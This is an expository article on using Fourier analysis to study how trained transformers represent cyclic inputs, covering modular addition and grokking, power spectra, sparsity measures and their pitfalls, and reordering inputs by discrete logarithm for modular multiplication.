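# Fourier analysis of number and periodic representations in trained transformers

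## Fourier analysis, cyclic inputs and the parts of a transformer

Fourier analysis rewrites a list of values as a sum of waves. Researchers who study trained neural networks use it when the inputs form a cycle, as hours, months, last digits and remainders after division do. They take the network's vector for each input, in order around the cycle, and calculate which waves the vectors contain. The method caught on after Nanda, Chan and colleagues published *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to add two numbers modulo 113, which means finding the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. The vectors for 0 to 112 could have contained 56 frequencies, but only six had appreciable size. In effect, the network had placed the numbers on a few circles, and it added two numbers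 by adding their angles. Modular addition has since become a standard test case. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes this to the task being simple to define but having surprisingly complex learning dynamics.

The "grokking" in the 2023 title is generalisation that appears long after a network has fitted its training data. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022. In the modulo 113 runs, the network soon answered every training pair correctly but kept failing on unseen pairs until around 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100%.

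A few tall peaks in a spectrum can reveal something about the network, but they can also result from the symmetry of the inputs, the statistics of the training data, or the analyst's choice of waves. Telling these cases apart takes a little algebra and some idea of where the numbers are located in a transformer.

### Cyclic groups

The integers 0 to N−1, with addition that wraps around to 0 at N, form the cyclic group of size N. For instance, 100 + 50 = 37 modulo 113. *Discovering Transforms* (Bamieh, 2018), a tutorial on the mathematics used below, draws the group as N equally spaced points on a circle. The number n is at angle 2πn/N, and adding two numbers means adding their angles.

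Sets whose elements combine in the same way count as the same group. Counting months is addition modulo 12, so three months after November is February. Language models have periodic structure for months and weekdays too, a result that *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) credits to Engels and colleagues. The numbers 0 to 999 in ordinary text are a less clear case, because 999 is not next to 0 in any everyday sense, though the last digits do repeat in a cycle of ten.

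### From token to logits

A transformer receives its input as tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a word, a piece of a word or, in modular arithmetic, a whole number. Each token enters as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the position for that token and 0 everywhere else. All one-hot vectors are equally far apart, so this encoding does not place 5 closer to 6 than to any other number. The embedding matrix $W_E$ replaces the one-hot vector with a list of learned numbers, the token's embedding. In the modulo 113 network, an embedding has 128 entries.

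*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each position in the input as having a residual stream, a running sum that starts as the embedding. Every later layer reads from this sum through a linear map and adds its output back. Attention heads move information from one position to another. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the stream and passes it through a nonlinear function, often ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. Finally, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the stream into logits, one score for each possible answer, and the network predicts the answer with the highest score.

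The modulo 113 network has a single layer of each kind, with four attention heads and 512 neurons. Its input has the form "a b =", and the answer comes out at the position of the equals sign. If $t_i$ is the one-hot vector at position $i$ (counting from 0) and $p_i$ a learned vector that marks the position, the whole computation is

$$x_i^{(0)} = W_E t_i + p_i$$

$$x^{(1)} = x_2^{(0)} + \text{(outputs of the four attention heads)}$$

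$$x^{(2)} = x^{(1)} + W_{out}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{in}\,x^{(1)})$$

$$\text{logits} = W_U\, x^{(2)}$$

The residual stream has no privileged basis. As Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the model's behavior. A single coordinate of an embedding therefore means little by itself, and a sensible measurement should give the same result after a rotation. It makes sense to study MLP neurons one at a time, however, because ReLU acts on each of them separately.

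### The discrete Fourier transform

Take N numbers $x_0, \dots, x_{N-1}$, one for each member of the cycle. Their discrete Fourier transform (DFT) is another list of N numbers,

$$\hat{x}_k = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n\, e^{-2\pi i k n/N}, \qquad k = 0, \dots, N-1,$$

and the inverse transform recovers the original list exactly:

$$x_n = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \hat{x}_k\, e^{2\pi i k n/N}.$$

The frequency k is the number of full turns the wave makes over the N inputs, and the period T = N/k is the number of steps per turn. When N = 113, frequency 14 has a period of about 8.07 steps.

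The complex exponential combines a cosine and a sine, since $e^{-i\theta} = \cos\theta - i\sin\theta$. The real part of $\hat{x}_k$ measures how much of the cosine at frequency k the data contain, and the imaginary part does the same for the sine, with its sign reversed. For real data, frequency N−k carries the same information as frequency k (it is the same wave turning backwards), so only about half of the coefficients are needed. With N = 113, that leaves one constant and 56 cosine and sine pairs, which together make up the original 113 numbers. When N is even, frequency N/2 has no sine, only a cosine that alternates between +1 and −1.

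Each pair adds up to a single wave. Writing $\hat{x}_k = |\hat{x}_k|\,e^{i\varphi_k}$, frequencies k and N−k together contribute

$$\frac{2}{N}\,|\hat{x}_k|\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k n}{N} + \varphi_k\right).$$

The angle $\varphi_k$ is the phase, which sets where the wave peaks, and $|\hat{x}_k|^2$ is the power. Shifting every value m steps around the cycle changes the phases but not the powers.

The waves are orthogonal to one another, and each has squared length N, so total power survives the transform up to a constant:

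$$\sum_n |x_n|^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k |\hat{x}_k|^2.$$

If the total is fixed, a taller peak at one frequency therefore leaves less power for the others. Some authors, including Fu and colleagues, put a factor $1/\sqrt{N}$ in front of the DFT, which makes the two totals equal. Bamieh omits it because it would clutter the eigenvalue result below. The factor doesn't change the shape of a spectrum, but this choice alone can make power values from two papers differ by a factor of N.

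An embedding is a vector $e(n)$ and not a single number, so one applies the DFT to each of its d coordinates along the input index n and adds up the powers:

$$P_k = \sum_{j=1}^{d} |\hat{e}_k^{(j)}|^2.$$

This is the power spectrum. It is a squared length over the coordinates, so rotating the residual stream does not change it. At a single frequency the embeddings have the form $u\cos(2\pi kn/N) + v\sin(2\pi kn/N)$ for two fixed vectors u and v. They lie on a circle only if u and v are perpendicular and have equal length. Otherwise they lie on an ellipse, or on a line if u and v are parallel. All three shapes can have the same power, so the power spectrum does not distinguish between them.

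### Why cyclic symmetry produces waves

A circulant matrix is an N × N matrix whose entries depend only on the difference between row and column index, modulo N. The entry in row r and column s is $a_{r-s}$, so the list $a_0, \dots, a_{N-1}$ determines the whole matrix. Such matrices arise whenever a relation between two members of a cycle depends only on how many steps separate them. The DFT waves are eigenvectors of every circulant matrix.

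The proof takes one substitution. Let w be the wave with entries $w_s = e^{2\pi i k s/N}$. Row r of the product Cw is $\sum_s a_{r-s}\, e^{2\pi i k s/N}$. Put $j = r - s$. Since both the list a and the wave repeat after N steps, the sum still runs once round the cycle, and

$$(Cw)_r = \sum_{j} a_j\, e^{2\pi i k (r-j)/N} = e^{2\pi i k r/N}\sum_j a_j\, e^{-2\pi i k j/N} = \hat{a}_k\, w_r.$$

So the matrix only rescales the wave, by a factor equal to the DFT of the list at frequency k. The argument holds for any list, so the list's values affect only the eigenvalues, not the eigenvectors. Bamieh derives the same result in a way that explains it better. A matrix is circulant exactly when it commutes with the shift, meaning that shifting the input by one step and then applying the matrix gives the same result as applying the matrix and then shifting. Matrices that commute with the shift share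 its eigenvectors, which are the waves.

A small case makes this concrete. With first row (2, 1, 0, 1),

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 2&1&0&1\\ 1&2&1&0\\ 0&1&2&1\\ 1&0&1&2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

| Frequency | Wave | C times the wave | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (4, 4, 4, 4) | 4 |
| 1, cosine | (1, 0, −1, 0) | (2, 0, −2, 0) | 2 |
| 1, sine | (0, 1, 0, −1) | (0, 2, 0, −2) | 2 |
| 2 | (1, −1, 1, −1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |

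The eigenvalues for the complex waves k = 0, 1, 2, 3 are 4, 2, 0 and 2, in that order. *What Is a Circulant Matrix?* (2022) provides a quick check by writing any circulant matrix as a polynomial in K, the matrix that shifts by one step. Here C = 2I + K + K³. The eigenvalues of K are 1, i, −1 and −i, and substituting them for λ in 2 + λ + λ³ gives 4, 2, 0 and 2. The cosine and the sine share the eigenvalue 2, so any mixture of them is also an eigenvector, and software may return a wave with an arbitrary phase.

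Suppose the entries of C are inner products between the embeddings of the four seasons. The inner product is 2 for a season with itself, 1 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite seasons. The embeddings $e(n) = (1, \cos(\pi n/2), \sin(\pi n/2))$ have these inner products and lie on a circle. A principal component analysis, which looks for the directions in which the vectors vary most, would find that circle. The circle arises because similarity falls evenly with distance around the year, so it can appear without any training to calculate with seasons.

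Symmetry alone does not make a spectrum sparse. The identity matrix, for example, is circulant, but all its eigenvalues are 1. It is also the matrix of inner products between one-hot vectors, so the raw input of the modulo 113 network has equal power at every frequency. The input encoding therefore cannot explain the network's six peaks.

### Probes and interventions

A spectrum describes either a network's weights or its activations, the internal values it produces on a particular input. Analysts use a few other tools to find out whether anything depends on a peak in the spectrum.

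A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained to read a property from a model's internal vectors. For example, Fu and colleagues train a logistic regression to predict the remainder when n is divided by T from the embedding of n. If the probe succeeds on numbers it has not seen, the information is present in a form that a linear map can extract, but this does not show that the model itself extracts it.

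Ablation removes a component of an activation, by setting it to zero or to its average, and measures how the output changes. For a direction in the residual stream with unit vector ŵ, *Refit the Probe* (2026) computes h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ, which subtracts from the activation h its part along ŵ. The paper warns in its subtitle that "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test", because other directions may carry the same information. If they do, a new probe trained after the ablation would find it again.

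Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the one it had on another input. If replacing the activation for 3 with the activation for 7 changes the answer as expected, that component plausibly carries the number. *Position* (2026), a paper on the assumptions behind causal claims in this field, lists three that patching relies on: that the chosen components cover all the causal pathways, that the swap does not activate parallel circuits that are normally inactive, and that the measured behaviour reflects the property being studied. Published studies often leave these assumptions unstated.

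### Three claims about a spectrum

People who report Fourier structure in a network may be making any of three claims, and these need very different amounts of evidence.

The weakest claim is that a Fourier basis can express the data. This is always true because the DFT is invertible. Even a list of 113 dice rolls has a DFT, and the inverse DFT recovers the rolls.

A stronger claim is that the data are sparse in that basis, with most of the power in a few frequencies. This is sometimes true, and it depends on both the data and the basis. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) analysed a transformer trained to multiply modulo 113. For the same weights, the spectrum was nearly flat with the numbers in their usual order and had four peaks after they were reordered to suit multiplication.

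A spectrum alone cannot show that the network computes with the sparse components, which is the claim most readers take away. Fu and colleagues found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in a count of how often each number occurs in a training corpus, with no network involved. They found the same peaks in the embeddings of an LSTM, an older kind of language model, but a linear probe could not recover the remainders from those embeddings better than chance. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes the same point about network components in general, that a description of what a component does is a hypothesis until someone has validated it.

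Fu and colleagues count the modulo 113 study among those that infer modular structure from a spectrum. That seems unfair, because Nanda and colleagues also removed frequencies from the logits one at a time and found that the loss rose sharply for only five of them. The embedding had six frequency peaks, but the later layers appear to make little use of the sixth.

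## Computing a spectrum and measuring how sparse it is

The six peaks in the modulo 113 embedding come from a short calculation, which works the same way for any model whose inputs form a cycle:

1. Collect one vector per input. For an embedding matrix, these are the embeddings of the N numbers, without the equals sign or other special tokens. For activations, run the model once per input, keep the rest of the prompt the same, and record the vector at one fixed layer and position. Stack the vectors in cyclic order to get an N × d matrix.
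2. Centre the matrix by subtracting the average of the N vectors from each of them.
3. Apply the DFT along the input axis, once for each of the d coordinates. (A transform along the other axis would mean nothing, because the coordinates of the residual stream have no natural order.)
4. Square the absolute values and add them up over the d coordinates.
5. Add the power at N−k to the power at k. If N is even, leave frequency N/2 as it is.

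*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues, 2024) includes code that does the same thing with explicit cosines and sines, each scaled to length 1. Many papers plot the norm, which is the square root of the power and makes small components look larger.

People often skip centring, which leaves the average vector's power in the spectrum at frequency 0, the constant. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained networks on addition modulo 97 and measured how much of the embedding's power was in its five strongest frequencies. They found 98.5% for a transformer and about 75% for two multilayer perceptrons, and suggested that attention promotes sparsity. However, the transformer's five include frequency 0, which they attribute to the way this transformer averages over positions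 before producing its output. The constant would have to hold about 94% of the power for the other four frequencies to fall to 75% of what remains, so the transformer's embedding is probably still sparser, but centring first would have shown whether it is. They also analysed only one training run per network.

### Functions of two inputs

A neuron's activation in a modular addition network depends on both a and b, and so do an attention score and a logit. Each therefore gives an N × N grid of values f(a, b), and the DFT runs along both axes:

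$$\hat f_{k,l} = \sum_{a=0}^{N-1}\sum_{b=0}^{N-1} f(a,b)\, e^{-2\pi i (ka+lb)/N}.$$

The terms with l = 0 are waves in a alone, those with k = 0 are waves in b alone, and the rest are products of a wave in a and a wave in b. The logits form one grid per possible answer, so Nanda and colleagues transformed each grid and then took the norm over the answers. Only 20 components were appreciably large. They formed five 2 × 2 blocks, one for each key frequency (a frequency the network uses for its answer). Each block contained the four products of a cosine or sine in a with a cosine or sine in b.

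The attention scores of the same network look quite different. With $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, the attention that each head pays to a is close to

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + h(a) - h(b), \qquad h(n) = r\cos(w_k n + \varphi),$$

where h is a single wave whose frequency k, size r and phase φ depend on the head. This formula explains 98% to 99% of the variance in all four heads. It has no product terms, so the scores alone do not yet combine the two numbers.

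This split can help locate the layer where a network combines its inputs. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) used it on an image generator that receives pictures of two letters, each standing for a number modulo 23, and draws the letter for their sum. They found one-input waves at four frequencies in the attention layer. Just before the nonlinearity of the next layer, these waves had mostly disappeared and product terms dominated.

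Analysts often plot the grid as a heatmap and look for diagonal stripes. Suppose f depends only on the sum, so that f(a, b) = g(a + b) with the sum taken modulo N. Substituting s = a + b gives

$$\hat f_{k,l} = \sum_s g(s)\, e^{-2\pi i l s/N} \sum_a e^{-2\pi i (k-l)a/N}.$$

The sum over a equals N when k = l and 0 otherwise, so all the power is at equal frequencies in a and b. A wave in a + b keeps the same value when a goes up by one and b goes down by one, so it appears in the heatmap as parallel stripes along that diagonal. Nguyen interprets such stripes the same way for multiplication, after reordering the inputs.

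Stripes along the other diagonal mean that f depends on a − b. The 2 × 2 blocks cannot separate the two cases if one plots only their sizes, since

$$\cos w(a \pm b) = \cos wa \cos wb \mp \sin wa \sin wb$$

differ only in a sign. A single product such as cos wa cos wb contains both waves in equal parts and gives a lattice of spots. It is safer to calculate the share of the non-constant power at k = l than to judge stripes by eye.

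### Measures of sparsity

Papers summarise a spectrum with several measures, which can differ on which of two spectra is sparser. The table applies them to three invented spectra with 56 frequencies each. The last row shows Fourier Frequency Density, a measure by Furuta and colleagues, calculated here on the assumption that the cosine and sine parts are equally large.

| Measure | 56 norms of 1 | 4 norms of 24, 52 of 1 | Norms of 24, 13, 11, 6 and 4, 51 of 1 |
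|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the norms | 0 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Gini coefficient of the powers | 0 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Inverse participation ratio | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Its reciprocal | 56 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| Share of power, top frequency | 2% | 24% | 59% |
| Share of power, top five | 9% | 98% | 95% |
| Peak over median, norms | 1 | 24 | 24 |
| Peak over median, powers | 1 | 576 | 576 |
| Fourier Frequency Density | 1 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

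The Gini coefficient comes from the study of income inequality. With n values sorted from smallest to largest,

$$G = \frac{2}{n}\cdot\frac{x_1 + 2x_2 + \dots + n x_n}{x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n} - \frac{n+1}{n}.$$

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all values are equal and 1 − 1/n when only one of the n values is above zero. In *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, Hurley and Rickard (2008) tested fifteen measures against six requirements. For example, multiplying every value by a constant should not change the sparsity, moving part of a large value to a small one should lower it, and adding zeros should raise it. Only the Gini coefficient met all six.

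The requirement about zeros is a problem here because the number of frequencies grows with the modulus. A spectrum with five equal peaks and zeros elsewhere has a Gini coefficient of 0.91 for addition modulo 113, which has 56 frequencies, but 0.83 modulo 59, which has 29. The coefficient therefore works best for comparing a matrix with itself, for instance at different points in training, as Nanda and colleagues did. It also depends heavily on whether it is calculated from norms or powers, as the second column of the table shows.

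The inverse participation ratio (IPR) comes from physics, where it measures how localised a wave is. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) introduced it to measure how far a network has learned periodic weights for modular addition. Its general form, as *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* gives it, is $(\|x\|_{2r}/\|x\|_2)^{2r}$ for a list of Fourier coefficients x and an integer r above 1. For r = 2 and powers $P_k$ this becomes

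$$\mathrm{IPR} = \frac{\sum_k P_k^2}{\left(\sum_k P_k\right)^2}.$$

If m frequencies share the power equally, the IPR is 1/m, so its reciprocal gives an effective number of frequencies. Nguyen reports "inverse participation ratios" of 52.7 and 4.1 for the same embedding in two orderings. These are apparently reciprocals, since an IPR cannot exceed 1. If every value is duplicated, the IPR halves but the Gini coefficient stays the same. So leaving out step 5, which means listing k and N−k separately, gives an IPR of 0.5 for a perfect wave instead of 1.

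Papers in this area usually compute the IPR for single neurons. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) calculates it for each neuron's weights and then averages over the network. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) constructs a solution by hand that has the maximum IPR of 1. Trained networks can be well below that. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) found averages of 0.43 in a network that grokked and 0.53 in one that learned steadily. An IPR of 0.43 doesn't distinguish a neuron whose power is shared by two or three frequencies from one where a single frequency holds about 65% and the rest is spread thinly. The average over neurons also doesn't measure how many frequencies the whole network uses. If every neuron had a single frequency but the neurons together covered all frequencies evenly, the average IPR would be 1 even though the network's total spectrum would be flat.

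The share of power at the top frequency is easier to interpret. In centred data it equals the fraction of variance explained by the best-fitting cosine and sine at that frequency, since the waves are orthogonal. On the grid of pairs, the fraction depends on which terms the fit includes. Nanda and colleagues approximated each neuron by a polynomial of degree two in the sines and cosines of a single frequency, which explained more than 85% of the variance for 433 of 512 neurons. Nguyen measured the largest share of power at one frequency in the two-dimensional transform, and found that it exceeded 85% for 496 of 512 neurons. Because the measures differ, these counts don't show that Nguyen's network is cleaner. Kim and colleagues summarise all the shares by their entropy, which is low when a few frequencies dominate.

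Fu and colleagues divide the spectrum by its median. A few peaks hardly change the median, so this works well for finding peaks, but the ratio has no upper limit and mostly reflects how low the background is. They call the result a magnitude spectrum but define it using power, and the table shows how much the two differ.

### Furuta and colleagues' two measures

Furuta and colleagues wanted measures that would also work for subtraction, multiplication and polynomials modulo 97. They treat cosines and sines separately. Let $\mu_k$ and $\nu_k$ be the vectors of cosine and sine coefficients at frequency k, and M the number of frequencies. The Fourier Frequency Density (FFD) is the fraction of coefficients whose norm is above a threshold η, relative to the largest of their kind:

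$$\mathrm{FFD} = \frac{1}{2M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\left(\mathbb{1}\!\left[\frac{\|\mu_k\|}{\max_i \|\mu_i\|} > \eta\right] + \mathbb{1}\!\left[\frac{\|\nu_k\|}{\max_j \|\nu_j\|} > \eta\right]\right),$$

with η = 0.5. The Fourier Coefficient Ratio (FCR) measures how evenly cosine and sine share each frequency:

$$\mathrm{FCR} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\min\left(\frac{\|\mu_k\|}{\|\nu_k\|},\frac{\|\nu_k\|}{\|\mu_k\|}\right).$$

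During training on addition and subtraction, the FFD of the embedding fell and the FCR stayed high. For multiplication, the FFD stayed at 1 and the FCR fell. Both fell for ab + b.

The FCR depends on which input counts as 0, because relabelling the inputs can turn a cosine into a sine. It is also an unweighted average over frequencies, so in a network with five key frequencies out of 48, the other 43 largely determine it, and at those frequencies the ratio compares two small residual coefficients. The formula that Furuta and colleagues print for the coefficients sums over only half of the inputs, on which the waves are no longer orthogonal. Their code sums over all of them, so it is the version to follow when reimplementing these measures.

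### How many key frequencies?

A count of peaks needs a cut-off. Take the last spectrum in the table, with norms of 24, 13, 11, 6 and 4 above a background of 1:

| Rule | Frequencies counted |
|---|---|
| Above half of the largest power | 1 |
| Above half of the largest norm | 2 |
| Above five times the median norm | 4 |
| Above a tenth of the largest norm | 5 |

Furuta and colleagues use the second rule, applied to cosines and sines separately, and Nguyen uses the third. Any such count depends on a cut-off, which Hurley and Rickard consider a serious weakness. The cut-off matters less when the peaks are far above the background, as in the table's four-peak spectrum, where all four rules give a count of four.

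The choice of threshold can also affect conclusions about training. Furuta and colleagues tried several values of η. With a low η, the FFD started to fall only after test accuracy had reached 100%, and with a high η it fell too early, so they chose 0.5. The FFD's close match with the moment of generalisation is therefore partly a result of that choice, and is weaker evidence than it looks. I would want the full sorted list of powers next to any count, or at least the count at two or three cut-offs.

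### A ramp that never repeats

Some tall peaks come from data with no periodicity at all. Take the list 0, 1, 2, …, N−1 and write $z = e^{-2\pi i k/N}$, so that $z^N = 1$. Subtracting z times the sum from the sum itself leaves

$$(1-z)\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} n z^n = -N, \qquad\text{so}\qquad |\hat x_k| = \frac{N}{2\sin(\pi k/N)}.$$

For N = 1,000, this is about 159,155 at frequency 1, 79,578 at frequency 2 and 1,618 at frequency 100 (period 10). After centring and pairing, 61% of the power is at frequency 1 and 89% is in the five lowest frequencies, a larger top-five share than Manir and Rupa found in their perceptrons. The IPR is 0.40, and the largest power is about 50,000 times the median.

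The cause is the jump from 999 back to 0, which are adjacent in a DFT. An embedding that contains a direction for the size of a number will show this pattern, with power at frequency k falling smoothly from k = 1, roughly as 1/k². A real peak at period 10 rises above the frequencies next to it, so it helps to compare the power at each frequency with its neighbours as well as with the median.

The remedy is to fit a straight line in n to each coordinate and subtract it before the transform. This is suitable for the numbers 0 to 999, but not for months or remainders, where the last input is next to the first. There the fit would remove 61% of the power of a sine that completes one cycle over the inputs. The loss is smaller for shorter periods, falling to about 0.6% for a sine with ten cycles. Subtracting a line also leaves some of a curved trend behind, such as one that follows the logarithm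 of n.

### A wave between two frequencies

The DFT only has whole frequencies. A wave of period 3 over 1,000 numbers makes 333⅓ turns, so it has no frequency of its own, and its power leaks into the neighbours. At a distance δ from the true frequency, the share is approximately

$$\left(\frac{\sin \pi\delta}{\pi\delta}\right)^2.$$

Frequency 333 is a third of a step from the wave's true frequency and gets about 68% of the power. Frequency 334 is two thirds of a step away and gets about 17%, and the other frequencies share the remaining 15%. The top share drops from 100% to 68% and the IPR from 1 to 0.5, so a single pure wave looks like two frequencies. Periods 2, 5 and 10 divide 1,000 and do not leak, so period 3 will look less sparse than they do even when its wave is just as pure.

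One solution is to make N a multiple of the period. Over the numbers 0 to 998, a wave of period 3 completes exactly 333 cycles, so all its power is at one frequency. The numbers 0 to 989 work for periods 2, 3, 5 and 10, since 990 is a multiple of all four. Fu and colleagues likewise assume that the period divides N when they sort numbers into remainder classes.

One can estimate an unknown period by regressing the centred vectors on cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T) for many candidate values of T, then choosing the T that explains the largest fraction of the variance. T need not be a whole number or divide N. Two waves with periods near T are still hard to separate if their periods differ by less than about T²/N. With N = 1,000, that is 0.009 for periods near 3 and 10 for periods near 100.

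## Choosing the group and the order of the inputs

The DFT treats the inputs as a cycle, with each one step from the next. The usual order 0, 1, 2, … fits addition modulo 113, because adding 1 moves every number by one step. Multiplication moves the numbers differently, and the spectrum of a network that multiplies can look unstructured in the usual order. Furuta and colleagues trained transformers to multiply modulo 97 and found that the embedding contained all frequencies in about equal amounts, mostly as cosines. Nguyen attributes this to the order of the inputs and orders them by discrete logarithm instead.

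### The discrete logarithm

The nonzero numbers modulo a prime p also form a cyclic group under multiplication. It has p − 1 members, and one step around the cycle means multiplying by a fixed number, the generator. With p = 7 and generator 3, the cycle is:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3, modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The next power is 1 again. Each number from 1 to 6 appears once, and its exponent is its discrete logarithm. Multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents modulo 6. For example, 2 and 6 have exponents 2 and 3, which add up to 5, and the fifth power of 3 is 5. Multiplying directly gives the same result, since 2 × 6 = 12 leaves remainder 5 when divided by 7. The exponents of 4 and 5 add up to 9, which is 3 modulo 6, so their product is 6.

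To analyse a network that multiplies, one lists its embeddings in the order of the powers of 3 (1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 in this example) and applies the ordinary DFT. In this order, the DFT's waves are the characters of the multiplicative group, where a character is a wave that fits a given commutative group. Zero is not a power of 3, so Nguyen left it out of the task.

A network working modulo 113 can memorise discrete logarithms instead of calculating them, because there are only 112 and the embedding already stores a separate vector for every number. Finding discrete logarithms is a well-known hard problem in cryptography, as *Machine learning for modular multiplication* (2024) points out, but cryptographers use enormous numbers.

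### Nguyen's comparison

Nguyen used the architecture and training settings of the modulo 113 addition network and trained on 30% of the 12,544 pairs. The powers of 3 run through all the nonzero numbers modulo 113 as well, so 3 served as the generator again. The same trained weights gave these results:

| Measure | Usual order | Order of powers |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embedding's norms | 0.071 | 0.579 |
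| Frequencies above five times the median norm | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their power at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |
| Average share of a neuron's power at its top frequency | 5.4% | 92.5% |

The four peaks are at frequencies 2, 8, 47 and 56. Nguyen found between four and seven peaks for each of ten primes from 59 to 113. About 80% of the networks trained with different random seeds at p = 113 showed the pattern.

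This short, single-author workshop paper doesn't say whether the other 20% of seeds failed to generalise or solved the task in another way. It also reports no ablation or patching, so the evidence that the network computes with these four waves is indirect.

Removing frequency 47 from the logits would test Nguyen's account. The 56th power of 3 is −1 modulo 113, so a and 113 − a are 56 steps apart in the new order, which is half the cycle. A wave with an even frequency makes a whole number of turns in 56 steps, so it has the same value at both. Of the four peak frequencies, only 47 is odd. If the account is right, removing it should leave the network unable to distinguish c from 113 − c, and accuracy should fall to about 50%.

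Earlier work had also used the discrete logarithm. Nguyen seems to be mistaken in counting *Grokking Modular Polynomials* among the earlier studies that used the usual order and found a dense spectrum. That paper gives hand-made weights for multiplication that are cosines of the discrete logarithm. Together these weights cover all frequencies, but each neuron has only one. The paper also reordered the weights of perceptrons trained modulo 97 by discrete logarithm and found that their inverse participation ratio rose during training. *Grokking modular arithmetic* had already given exact weights for any task that adds a function of one input to a function of the other, modulo p. Nguyen's contribution is to show the sparse spectrum in a transformer with ReLU neurons and to compare the two orders on the same weights.

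### Why the usual order gives a flat spectrum

A wave in the order of powers is spread as evenly as possible over the frequencies of the usual order. Take the wave

$$\chi(a) = e^{2\pi i m \log a/(p-1)}, \qquad \chi(0) = 0,$$

where log is the discrete logarithm and m is any frequency other than 0. Because logarithms turn products into sums, χ(ka) = χ(k)χ(a). The DFT of χ in the usual order is

$$\hat\chi_k = \sum_{a=1}^{p-1} \chi(a)\, e^{-2\pi i k a/p}.$$

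For k ≠ 0, put b = ka. As a runs through the nonzero numbers, so does b, and

$$\hat\chi_k = \frac{1}{\chi(k)} \sum_{b=1}^{p-1} \chi(b)\, e^{-2\pi i b/p} = \frac{\hat\chi_1}{\chi(k)}.$$

This sum is called a Gauss sum. Since χ(k) has absolute value 1, every nonzero frequency has the same power, and frequency 0 has none. If an embedding places the numbers on a circle in the order of the powers of a generator, its coordinates are the real and imaginary parts of χ, so its power spectrum in the usual order is also flat across the nonzero frequencies.

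The cosines that Furuta and colleagues found are consistent with this explanation. Waves with even frequencies in the order of powers have the same value at a and −a, so they contain only cosines in the usual order. Their networks would show a bias toward cosines if they relied mostly on even frequencies, as Nguyen's network does, with three of its four frequencies even. Their result for ab + a + b is also consistent. This polynomial equals (a + 1)(b + 1) − 1, which is multiplication with every label shifted by one. The shift should leave the spectrum flat but turn some of the cosines into sines, and Furuta and colleagues did find all frequencies, now with sine components. The inputs for this task should be ordered by the logarithm of a + 1.

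The additive transform in Nguyen's comparison has length 112 because the inputs exclude 0. It should have length 113, with the position for 0 left empty, to match the waves of addition modulo 113. By the same argument, a circle in the order of powers would have an exactly flat additive spectrum at the correct length, so the contrast between the two columns would probably remain.

Some tasks may have no suitable order. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* conjectures that networks learn a two-input polynomial when it has the form h(g₁(a) + g₂(b)), so that one can compute it by relabelling the inputs, adding them and relabelling the result. Furuta and colleagues found no sparse embedding for a² + ab + b², which they class as non-factorisable, and the network generalised only when it trained on at least 80% of the pairs.

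### Low and high frequencies

The usual order is not the only one that suits addition. Suppose one lists the numbers modulo 113 in steps of 8, as 0, 8, 16, …, 112, 7, 15 and so on. Since 113 is prime, the list reaches every number once. At its m-th entry, a wave of frequency 14 has the value

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi \cdot 14 \cdot 8m}{113}\right) = \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi \cdot 112m}{113}\right) = \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi m}{113}\right).$$

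In this order, it makes a single slow turn.

If u has no common factor with N (that is, u is a unit), listing the inputs in steps of u moves the power at frequency k to frequency ku modulo N. When N is prime, for any two nonzero frequencies, some u moves one to the other. The reordering only permutes the powers, so the Gini coefficient and the inverse participation ratio do not change. The task does not change either, because u(a + b) = ua + ub. One-hot inputs carry no information about the original labels, so it is meaningless to say that a network trained on them to add modulo 113 favours low frequencies. Relabelling does preserve the number of frequencies and their ratios modulo 113, so one can still count the frequencies or compare their ratios.

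Coefficients in the task have a similar effect. In the exact solution that *Grokking Modular Polynomials* gives for 2a + 3b, a neuron whose output weights have frequency k has input waves of frequency 2k in a and 3k in b. An analyst comparing the spectra of the two inputs should allow for this before concluding that the network treats them differently.

The choice of generator also relabels frequencies. Replacing 3 with another generator multiplies every logarithm modulo 113 by a unit modulo 112, which would move Nguyen's peaks at 2, 8 and 47. The peak at 56 would stay, because these units are odd and 56 times any odd number is 56 modulo 112. The wave at frequency 56 is +1 on the squares modulo 113 and −1 on the other nonzero numbers. When N is not prime, relabelling cannot exchange all frequencies, because it preserves the largest common factor of the frequency k and N.

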